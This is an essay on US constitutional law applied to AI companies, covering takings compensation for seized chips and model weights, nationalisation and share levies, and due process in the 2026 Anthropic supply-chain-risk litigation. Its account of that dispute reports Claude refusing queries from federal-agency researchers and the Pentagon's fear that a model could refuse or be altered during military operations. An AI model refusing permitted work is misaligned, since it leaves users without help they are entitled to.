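The government can take a business without moving anything off the premises. On May 1, 1943, with a national coal strike threatening, the Secretary of the Interior took possession of most of the country's mines. Mine managers had to agree to act as government agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property". The Pewee Coal Company later sued for the $36,128.96 it had lost under government control by October 12. In 1951 all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had taken the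 mine.

The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. A lower court had awarded Pewee only $2,241.26, the part of its loss that the court attributed to the government's management, and five justices upheld that sum. Four of them, led by Justice Black, reasoned that whoever runs a business must bear its losses. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses it caused. If the government seized a developer that was spending more on training than it earned, Black's rule would make taxpayers cover those losses, while Reed's would leave investors with the losses they would have suffered anyway. Lower courts normally follow the narrower opinion in a split like this, so they would probably apply Reed's rule.

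In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes movable goods, as it must when it takes land. To keep raisin prices stable, federal rules required growers to hand over part of their crop for free, 47 per cent in one season and 30 per cent in the next. The Horne family refused and turned away the government's trucks, so the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The government argued that growers kept a share of any profit it made on the raisins, and that they could grow something else. The Court rejected both arguments and cancelled the fine and the penalty.

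Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the government could have limited how many raisins the family sold without automatically owing them anything, even if they had lost just as much money. By the same distinction, an order to hand over a tenth of a company's chips would be a taking, but an order to leave a tenth of them idle might not be.

The rule for seizures fits less neatly when the government copies a model's weights, because the developer keeps its own file. Roberts quoted an 1882 opinion that the government may not appropriate or use a patented invention without paying, which suggests that officials can appropriate something intangible. The Court did not apply an automatic rule to Monsanto, but the company had submitted its data to get a permit. The rule seems to fit better when officials copy weights without the developer's consent. Courts base the payment on what the owner lost rather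 than what the government gained, so the government might owe only about a licence fee for a copy it ran solely on military networks. If the copy reached competitors, the developer could claim most of the model's value.

In some emergencies the government can destroy property without paying. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals there, and in 1952 the Supreme Court refused the companies compensation. Musser suggests that governments might use this emergency exception to defend laws that require AI developers to disclose information. The exception would more easily cover a server that officials disabled to stop an attack in progress, but it would hardly cover a data centre that they seized and used.

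### A hypothetical: 100,000 chips for six months

Suppose a state government takes 100,000 AI chips from a data-centre company, uses them for six months and returns them. Each chip is worth $30,000, so together they are worth $3 billion. All these figures are invented.

The state owes rent rather than $3 billion, because the company still owns the chips and gets them back. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it for more than three years. In the laundry's case, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1949 that the right compensation for a temporary taking is the rent the owner could probably have obtained. The same measure works for equipment. In a 1960 U.S. Supreme Court tax case, a trucking company had received the fair rental value of its facilities for a period of wartime government control.

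If such chips rent for $1 an hour, without electricity or a building, the rent for 100,000 of them over six months (about 4,380 hours) would be $438 million, or about 15 per cent of what the chips are worth. That rent already covers ordinary wear and the usual fall in value as chips age. If 2,000 of the chips came back ruined, and working ones were then worth $27,000 each, the state would owe another $54 million.

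Kimball had asked for a different measure, the fall in the property's market value between the day the Army took it and the day the Army returned it. In this example, a fall from $30,000 to $27,000 per chip would give the company $300 million. But if a shortage pushed the price up to $32,000, the company would receive nothing for six months without its chips. The Court rejected Kimball's measure partly because it could leave owners with no payment.

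The company may be able to show that $1 an hour is too low. When the government took a year's use of General Motors' Chicago warehouse in 1942, a jury awarded $38,597.86, based on long-term rents for empty space. General Motors said that moving out had cost it more than $46,000, and it still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial to find what a tenant already using the building would have charged a temporary occupier, and allowed moving costs as evidence of that price. A chip owner could likewise show what it cost to stop running jobs and move customers' data.

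The company could not recover lost profits. If it was a developer and the seizure delayed its next model by six months, it would have no claim for the missed sales, even if they were worth far more than the rent.

Lost customers are a partial exception. Because the Army took Kimball's whole plant, the laundry could not serve its customers, and the Court held that the government must pay what a buyer would have paid for the temporary use of that customer base. A cloud company would have a similar claim if it lost its entire service and could find no replacement, but not if it could rent other machines and keep its customers.

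### Restrictions on use

Until 1922, the takings clause mainly covered direct appropriation. That year, the Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law that stopped companies from mining coal under people's houses, and held that the government must also pay for a restriction that goes "too far". Courts call such a restriction a regulatory taking.

They usually decide how far is too far by the factors from Penn Central v. New York City (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station, and the city's landmarks commission refused permission. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the owner could still run the station profitably and could transfer some of its building rights to nearby sites. The factors are:

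- the economic impact of the restriction on the owner
- how far it interferes with reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly have counted on when it invested
- the character of the government's action, for instance whether it resembles a physical invasion or adjusts burdens across the public generally.

Judges compare the owner's loss with the value of the whole property, so the result may depend on what they count as the property. A ban on one model could destroy nearly all the value of that model's weights but only a small part of the value of a company that sells several. No court has settled what counts as the whole property for AI. The developer would argue that each set of weights is a separate trade secret, and the government would argue that the property is the whole business.

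#### Total loss

Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council created a stricter rule for land. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots, and in 1988 the state banned him from building homes on them. The trial court found that the ban had made the plots worthless. In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state that removes all economically beneficial use of land must pay for it, without any weighing of factors, unless the state shows that existing property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. For example, the Court said, the government would not owe compensation for ordering the removal of a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault.

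In the same opinion, Justice Scalia warned owners of other kinds of property that a new rule might make their goods "economically worthless", because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce. He limited this warning to goods whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. In Horne, the Court repeated the warning for regulations but refused to apply it to seizures. The two judges who struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law disagreed about whether the total-loss rule applies to property other than land, and the Supreme Court has not resolved that question.

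A developer could rely on Scalia's limit because it can use a model for its own research and programming as well as sell it. But if the government banned only sales, the developer would keep those internal uses, so its loss would not be total. The argument works best against an order to delete the weights or stop running the model altogether.

The government would then argue that the nuisance exception applies. It would need to show that ordinary law already forbade the release, because in Lucas the Court refused to accept a legislature's declaration of harm as sufficient. Judges would consider the harm, the value of the activity, how easily the parties could avoid the harm, and whether others remained free to do the same thing. A developer whose rivals were still selling equally capable models would therefore have a strong argument against the exception.

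#### Temporary bans

In Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), landowners argued that a ban on building around Lake Tahoe, imposed while the agency prepared a plan to protect the lake, had removed all use of their land while it lasted. The Supreme Court rejected their claim by six votes to three (Echeverria, 2002). Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) gives the length of the ban as 32 months, although the dissenters counted nearly six years. Justice Stevens held that the length of a delay is only one factor, according to the California Planning & Development Report. He added that courts should be especially sceptical of bans that last more than a year.

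### Eighteen days offline

The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If the model has a commercial life of two years and earns the same amount every day, 18 days account for about 2.5 per cent of its lifetime earnings.

Sales of a new model may be highest at launch. If they halved every six months, an 18-day ban starting at launch would cost the developer about 7 per cent of the model's sales over the two years. That loss is still far too small to count as a taking. In CCA Associates v. United States (2011), a law had kept a landlord in a federal housing programme for five extra years, at a cost of about 18 per cent of the property's value. The Federal Circuit found no taking and said it knew of no case in which a court had found one when the loss was below half.

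The other factors would help Anthropic only a little. It could argue that the Commerce Department had long told companies that remote access to software was not an export, and that the letter singled out one company. The government would reply that exporters of sensitive technology expect controls to change, and that Anthropic itself had switched the model off for Americans. A claim for compensation over the 18 days would almost certainly fail.

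A longer ban could produce a different result. If sales halve every six months, a ban covering the first six months would cost the developer about 53 per cent of the model's lifetime sales. In Tahoe-Sierra the majority reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends, but a model may not, because competitors release better ones in the meantime. A developer could fairly ask a court to treat the ban as a large permanent loss, though it would still have to overcome the government's national security reasons.

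### Wartime closures, sanctions and gun parts

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close. It wanted to save scarce equipment and hoped the miners would move to mines producing copper and other metals the military needed. The order lasted until June 30, 1945. Congress later let the owners sue despite their delay, and the Court of Claims decided in favour of six companies. The government estimated that it could owe between $30 million and $60 million.

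In United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing to gold companies that lost almost three years of production when it ordered their mines to close. The government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, whereas the owner of the Pewee mine recovered something because the government took possession of it. The Court also found the order a reasonable way to conserve resources in wartime, even though disappointingly few miners moved to other metals. An order to stop training new models so that engineers and electricity could go to military projects would look very similar.

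The Federal Circuit has also denied compensation to people who lost property under economic sanctions. Petros Paradissiotis held options to buy shares in an American oil company. The Treasury decided that he was acting for the Libyan government and froze the options, which expired before he could use them. In 2002 the court refused him compensation. In 1995 it had refused a New York landlord that lost rent when the government closed Yugoslav offices in its building. The court reasoned in these cases that anyone who deals with foreign governments should expect relations with them to change. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that lost foreign customers, but it does not extend to a ban on sales to Americans.

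The Federal Circuit has also rejected compensation claims over firearms. It ruled against the rifle importer Mitchell Arms and, in 2021, against owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly. The federal firearms agency had decided that bump stocks were illegal machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The court reasoned that ownership of the devices had always been subject to the existing ban on machine guns and to the agency's power to interpret it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the agency had misread the law. By then the deadline had passed, so owners who wanted to keep their bump stocks had needed an early injunction more than a claim for money.

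In 2020 another federal appeals court rejected a challenge to Maryland's ban on similar devices, partly because the state had not taken them for itself. An order to delete a model's weights would raise the same problem, since the developer would lose the weights without the government getting a copy.

#### The TikTok claim

TikTok made a takings claim against the 2024 law that required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to the American market. It argued that the law was a total taking because it would completely destroy its American business. In TikTok v. Garland (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because ByteDance could sell all or part of the business. TikTok had argued that a sale was impractical, but the judges thought that a main obstacle was China's export restrictions, for which Congress was not responsible. The Supreme Court did not consider the takings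 claim when it upheld the law in January 2025.

A law that required a developer's foreign owners to sell would probably survive a similar challenge. Under the decision, an owner might still win by proving that a forced sale would bring in almost nothing for reasons Congress created, such as a deadline too short to find a buyer.

### Nationalising a whole company

The Constitution allows a taking only for "public use", but this is a weak limit. In Kelo v. New London (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Connecticut city could take private homes for a redevelopment plan because economic development counted as a public purpose. Military use of a model would easily qualify. A developer would have a better objection if officials took its weights only to enrich a favoured competitor, since even the Kelo majority would not allow a transfer purely for a private party's benefit. Justice Thomas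 would require the government to use the property itself or give the public a legal right to use it. He repeated this view in Horne, but no other justice joined that opinion.

The price depends on what the government takes.

| What the government takes | Whom it pays | What the price covers | What the old owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected chips or buildings | The company | The market value of each item, without lost profits | The weights, the customers and the debts |
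| The whole business, which the government then runs | The company | The assets and the value of a working business with customers | The payment, after the company settles its debts |
| Existing shares | Each shareholder | The market value of the shares, which already reflects the company's debts | Any shares the government leaves |
| New shares that the company issues | Nobody, unless the government buys them or a court finds a taking | Whatever the deal provides | A smaller part of the company |

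Taking a company's shares is simpler for the government than taking its assets, because the company keeps its contracts, staff and licences. It may also be cheaper. Ordinary investors each own too little to control the company, so the government could gain control by paying them the market price, without a premium. A founder with enough votes to run the company could reasonably demand more. Courts have not decided how this would work for an AI company.

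#### Finding a market price

When property has a market price at the time and place of the taking, the government owes that price, as it did for requisitioned coal in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923). For a listed company, the natural starting point would be its share price. Model weights have no market price because developers almost never sell a leading model outright. The Kimball opinion allows other evidence for property that seldom changes hands, including what it was worth to the owner. For weights, that evidence might be the cost of training a replacement or the income the model was likely to earn before it became obsolete.

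Government demand can raise the market price of the property the government seizes. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a tugboat after its own need for vessels had raised the boat's value, and in United States v. Cors (1949) the Supreme Court excluded that increase from the payment. In an earlier land case, United States v. Miller (1943), the Court excluded the part of the price that came from speculation about what the government would have to pay. If investors bid up an AI company because they expected the government to buy it at a high price, a court should ignore the rise. Income from ordinary government contracts is harder to classify, because those contracts are part of a developer's normal business. Investors would expect some of that income without any seizure, so that part should count.

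If a president's threats to nationalise a developer cut its share price by a third, the government should not be able to buy at the lower price. The owner would have to separate the effect of the threats from that of ordinary bad news, which could take years of expert evidence. After several north-eastern railroads went bankrupt, Congress moved their lines into a new company, Conrail, in 1976. Penn Central, the largest of these railroads, did not settle its claim until 1980, for about $2.1 billion.

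### Stakes by agreement

The government does not owe compensation for shares that a company agrees to give it. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of Intel in a deal that used money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 programme to support American chip factories. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* reports that the Commerce Department paid Intel's grant early and released the company from most of the grant's obligations. The administration also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a permanent say over some company decisions, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. A Pentagon agreement could give the government 15 per cent of MP Materials, a mining company.

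Lawfare finds that the statutes neither clearly authorise such stakes nor clearly forbid them. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may bar an agency from acquiring a company to act on its behalf unless Congress specifically permits it, but a minority stake probably does not violate the Act. As with AIG, the company that could sue has agreed to the deal. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) objects that consent means less when the same government decides on a company's contracts, antitrust cases and data-centre permits. It says the administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025.

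A developer that gave in to government pressure could still claim that it did not truly consent, but it would struggle to prove a loss. During the 2009 rescue of the car industry, General Motors and Chrysler dropped many of their dealers, who said the government had demanded this in return for its loans. In A & D Auto Sales v. United States (2014), the Federal Circuit accepted that pressure on one company could amount to a taking from another, but it required the dealers to show that their franchises would have been worth something without the rescue. A healthy AI developer could meet that test more easily than a bankrupt carmaker's dealer, but it would also have to show that the threat was improper and that it had no realistic choice.

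### Senator Sanders's 50 per cent levy

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. At Anthropic's valuation of about $900 billion, half the company would be worth about $450 billion.

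In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, law professor Ilya Somin calls Sanders's plan to take shares in AI companies an obvious taking. Shares are private property, and he thinks seizing them is still a taking if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise the government could seize a house and call it a tax payable in land. He also stresses that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as their money. He argues that people whose work the companies used without permission should sue for damages, since they would get nothing from the levy.

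A serious reply is that Congress has a separate power to tax, and the Supreme Court has said repeatedly that taxes are not takings. In 1974 it upheld Pittsburgh's tax of 20 per cent on the gross receipts of private car parks, even though some of them said this left them with no profit. It also upheld a tax paid in goods in Leonard & Leonard v. Earle (1929), where Maryland made oyster packers hand over a tenth of their shells or pay the equivalent in money.

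Congress could call the levy a charge for doing business as a large AI corporation. In 1911 the Court upheld a federal tax on corporations as a charge for doing business in corporate form. If the companies paid in new shares, the government would not take anyone's existing ones. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to give the government half, and existing shareholders would keep their shares but own only half the company.

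Horne makes this reply difficult. Roberts distinguished the oyster case because Maryland owned the oysters and the packers had not disputed the state's power to tax their business. He also held that selling ordinary goods is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. Sanders's claim about collective knowledge treats training data like Maryland's oysters, as something that belonged to the public first. But much of the data, including books, code and pictures, belongs to individual copyright holders rather than the public, and the levy would transfer nothing to them.

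Somin has the better argument about the plan as Sanders describes it. A demand for half of a company's voting stock is much closer to taking part of the raisin crop than to an ordinary tax. Congress could weaken the objection by charging cash and letting companies choose to pay in shares, but it would then have no guarantee of control.

A cash levy would raise another constitutional problem. Congress must divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be absurd for a tax on a few companies concentrated in California. In Moore v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on shareholders' portions of foreign companies' undistributed profits, but expressly left open whether Congress could tax people's holdings. A tax on the companies' business would be safer than a tax on the value of their investors' shares.

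### Why payment usually does not stop a taking

Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in rural Pennsylvania that included a small graveyard. In 2012 her township ordered cemetery owners to let the public in during daylight. Under a 1985 precedent, she had to seek payment in state court before she could bring a takings claim in federal court. In Knick v. Township of Scott (2019), the Supreme Court overruled that precedent 5–4. It held that a government violates the takings clause as soon as it takes property without paying, and that the owner can go straight to federal court.

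Knick still did not gain a general right to block the township. Chief Justice Roberts kept the rule under which Monsanto lost its injunction, that an owner who can sue for payment afterwards cannot stop the taking. Owners can usually sue the federal government for payment. The federal civil-rights statute that Knick used allows suits against towns and counties but not states, so the chip owner in the hypothetical would probably have to sue the state in its own courts.

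An owner can sometimes stop the measure itself. If no law authorised it, as in the steel seizure, or if its purpose is purely private, the owner can seek an injunction without arguing about payment. A court may also block a law that provides no way to pay for what it takes, as happened when tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law. Musser therefore advises legislators to include a way for AI companies to claim compensation, as the pesticide law did.

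A levy like Sanders's could be another exception. In Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel (1998), a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices found a taking and thought the company could ask a court to stop the payments, because it made little sense to collect money only to give it back. A fifth justice voted for the company on other grounds. The same reasoning could apply to shares, but a statute bars most suits to stop the collection of a federal tax. If Congress wrote the levy into the tax code, a court might make the companies hand over the shares first and sue for a refund afterwards, and the government could vote the shares in the meantime.

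The Hornes refused the government's demand and raised the takings clause as a defence when it fined them. The Court allowed this because the raisin statute left them no claim under the Tucker Act. They won relief from the fine and the penalty after more than ten years of litigation, but received no money.

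## When a company must be heard before the government acts

A developer that cannot stop a measure or win payment for it may still have a right to be heard. A court first asks whether the company lost a liberty or property interest that the law protects. If so, the court decides what process the government owed and whether the government had to provide it before acting.

Courts answer the second question with a test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until officials read his doctors' reports, concluded that he had recovered and stopped paying him. He could have a full hearing, but only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

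- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the procedures used will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of extra procedures.

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. His benefits did not depend on being poor, doctors' reports are fairly reliable evidence, and the government would repay him if he won later. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

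For an AI developer, the first two factors can weigh heavily. A company that loses a year of sales cannot get the year back, and officials who have never trained a model may misunderstand how it works. The government's interest may outweigh both if officials have good reason to fear an attack.

### Reputation and the loss of a legal right

Damage to reputation does not by itself entitle anyone to a hearing. In Wisconsin v. Constantineau (1971), a police chief had posted notices in every liquor shop in his town forbidding the sale of alcohol to Norma Grace Constantineau for a year. State law allowed this for people whose heavy drinking caused trouble, and she had no chance to object. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing.

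Five years later, in Paul v. Davis, the Court refused the same protection to a newspaper photographer. The Louisville police had put his picture on a flyer of "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him. The Court explained that Constantineau had lost the right to buy liquor as well as her good name.

These two cases produced the stigma-plus doctrine, which requires a company to show that officials damaged its reputation and caused one of two further harms. Either the government took away a legal right, for instance by formally excluding the company from some public contracts, or the stigma was so severe that it largely shut the company out of its trade. A developer therefore has a protected liberty interest if the Pentagon publishes a list that calls it reckless and bars it from defence contracts, but not if a senator makes the same accusation in a speech that harms only its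 reputation.

### Ralls and the wind farms

A company that loses property does not need to prove damage to its reputation. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met the committee and made its case, but nobody had shown it the evidence.

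In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had deprived Ralls of property without due process. Under state law, Ralls owned the companies it had bought. The government argued that Ralls had taken a risk by completing the purchase without asking for clearance, but the court held that this did not weaken its property rights. Before the president made his decision final, officials should have told Ralls what they planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. They could withhold the classified evidence.

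The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. An AI developer with foreign owners could cite *Ralls* against an order to sell, and any developer could cite it against an order that took its weights or chips. The ruling entitled the company only to see the evidence and respond to it, and did not return its wind farms. The two sides settled in 2015.

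### Hesai and DJI

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied Ralls and two older cases about terrorist listings to Hesai, the Chinese lidar maker on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon may not buy from a listed company, and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy may not give it certain contracts, grants or loans. After Hesai sued over its first listing, the Pentagon withdrew that listing in October 2024 and immediately relisted the company on additional grounds. It showed Hesai the evidence only after the second decision was final.

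The Pentagon did not deny that the listing hurt Hesai's reputation. The exclusion from government contracts was the second harm, even though Hesai had not named a contract it wanted. The judges noted that nobody in Constantineau's case had asked whether she planned to buy alcohol that year.

The law that created the list does not mention notice, but the judges held that the Constitution required the government to give notice, share the unclassified evidence, and allow a reply. The reply could be in writing, and the government did not have to hold a trial-like hearing.

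The Pentagon's main defence was that the list protects national security. The judges accepted that this could affect the form of the process, for example by keeping classified papers secret, but not that it alone justified delaying the process until after the listing. To justify a delay, officials must explain specifically why giving notice to this company would harm security. The judges cited two cases where the government had done so, one in which it closed a Palestinian information office at a volatile moment in foreign relations, and one in which officials seized a yacht that its holders could have moved or hidden if warned. Against Hesai, the Pentagon had only a general fear that listed companies would hide their foreign ties.

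The Pentagon also argued that any mistake was harmless because Hesai had not described the evidence it would have offered. The trial judge had agreed, but the appeal judges did not require Hesai to prove that a reply would have changed the outcome. They wrote that when an agency skips a required procedure altogether, any uncertainty about the effect defeats the harmless-error argument. The second listing rested partly on new grounds, which Hesai had never had a chance to answer.

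DJI, the drone maker, lost its due process claim in the same court four days earlier, although it was on the same list, faced the same exclusions and had also received no notice. According to the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), DJI argued only that the stigma had largely shut it out of its trade. It did not argue that the automatic exclusion from contracts was enough, so the court treated that argument as forfeited.

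DJI fell well short on the argument it did make. It had lost two large customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones, but it remained the market leader. The court contrasted DJI with a company in a 1980 case, a dairy that sold almost entirely to the government. Most large AI developers would also fail this test because they have millions of private customers, though a start-up that sells only to the military might pass.

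### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The facts below come mainly from the ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated them as undisputed unless it noted otherwise.

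In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its own AI platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

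The two sides exchanged drafts from December, politely for the most part. The dispute came to a head in nine days:

- February 24: At the meeting where he threatened Anthropic with a blacklisting or the Defense Production Act, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. His deadline was 5 p.m. on February 27.
- February 26: Amodei refused publicly, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".
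- February 27: At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed up to six months for agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He added: "This decision is final."
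- March 2: Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that became the government's justification. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's hostility in the press.
- March 3: Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes.
- March 4: Anthropic received notice and 30 days to appeal. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

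Anthropic saw the papers behind the determinations only after it had sued.

#### The two statutes

| | Defence procurement law, passed in 2011 | Federal supply-chain law, passed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What officials must fear | Sabotage, malicious tampering or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious tampering or other manipulation |
| Notice to the company first | Not required by the statute | Required, with 30 days to reply, unless national security is urgent |
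| Which court ruled | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won, August 27, 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws also require officials to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In an urgent case, the 2018 law lets an agency exclude a company before notifying it. The agency must then send the notice as soon as practicable, consider the company's reply and change its decision if the reply warrants it.

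### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk. She reasoned that Congress had passed that law to deal with hidden threats such as malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and defended them in public. If a supplier became a potential adversary whenever it insisted on its terms, the word "adversary" would not limit the secretary's power.

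She also found that Hegseth had claimed milder measures would not work, though nothing in the record discussed any. His letters to Congress left out the explanation the law required. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, and she held that they were not harmless. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

On due process, Lin relied on Hesai, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The designation labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States, and the president had accused it of endangering American lives. Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work and to work with defence contractors. Lin found that these harms were enough to establish a liberty interest under the stigma-plus doctrine. The government cited press reports that Anthropic's revenue was still growing, but Lin gave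 them little weight because they covered months when her preliminary order had already blocked the measures.

Lin did not decide whether Anthropic had also lost property, for instance in its existing contracts. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for a developer whose business the government disrupts without a public accusation or formal exclusion.

Anthropic proved more about the risk of error than Hesai had to. Michael's memorandum rested mainly on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the military was using it. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. To alter Claude, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. One exchange of letters in February could have cleared this up.

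The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards or go to court. Lin held that a chance to challenge the decision afterwards is enough only when officials have a strong reason to act first, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money once warned. She found no such reason. The Pentagon decides when any new Claude model enters its systems, so officials had time to hold a hearing before acting on worries about future models.

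The 2011 law does not require notice to the company, and Lin accepted that officials will often be able to act without notice. Many of their targets will be foreign actors with no constitutional rights, or companies that hardly depend on federal work. But Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, a ground that does not depend on whether the company was heard.

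### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, by a vote of two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word covers hidden interference, like the sabotage and malicious tampering listed beside it. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but found that motive is irrelevant under the law. The majority did not reject Lin's reading of the older law, which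 refers to an adversary.

Henderson read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the older law and would have ruled for Anthropic, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On her reading, Anthropic was never a supply-chain risk, so the quality of the notice would not matter.

The majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because of the national security stakes. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two pieces of evidence, Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a federal agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms.

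Similar evidence looks weaker in the California record. The agency there was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. A Pentagon official also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, but no one disputed that Amodei had since told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

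#### The government's case

The Pentagon has a serious argument even if Anthropic is not malicious. A commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that it will do what he asks, because soldiers may die if it refuses at the wrong moment. Nobody can fully inspect a model's weights to learn what it will refuse. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

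Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because officials cannot try every situation a war might produce. Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision on these grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

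The Pentagon may also have been consistent in threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and a blacklist in the same meeting, because it wanted Claude without the two limits and thought it unreliable with them. This also explains why Michael was still negotiating on March 4, since a deal would have removed at least part of the problem. The government weakened this explanation by telling the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed that risk.

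The government can say that Anthropic had notice through three months of negotiations and a clear warning on February 24 that gave a date and named a penalty. Hesai had nothing comparable. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a chance to respond after the designation. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that in early June the Pentagon told the company it had reconsidered and was keeping the designation. The government could argue that an earlier reply would have changed nothing.

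This answers only part of Anthropic's complaint. The company knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but not that officials believed it could access a model after deployment, the accusation it could most easily disprove. Officials may also be slower to change their minds after a cabinet secretary has publicly called the decision final.

#### Was it urgent?

The 2018 law lets officials skip advance notice only for an urgent national security interest. In April the panel refused to suspend the designation and called the meaning of that phrase one of several "novel and difficult" questions in the case, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September the majority upheld the immediate designation and rejected the due process claim.

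The argument for urgency is that the country was at war, and 30 days is a long time to wait for letters if officials have real doubts about a tool that soldiers are using. But Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon moved to other products. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in March.

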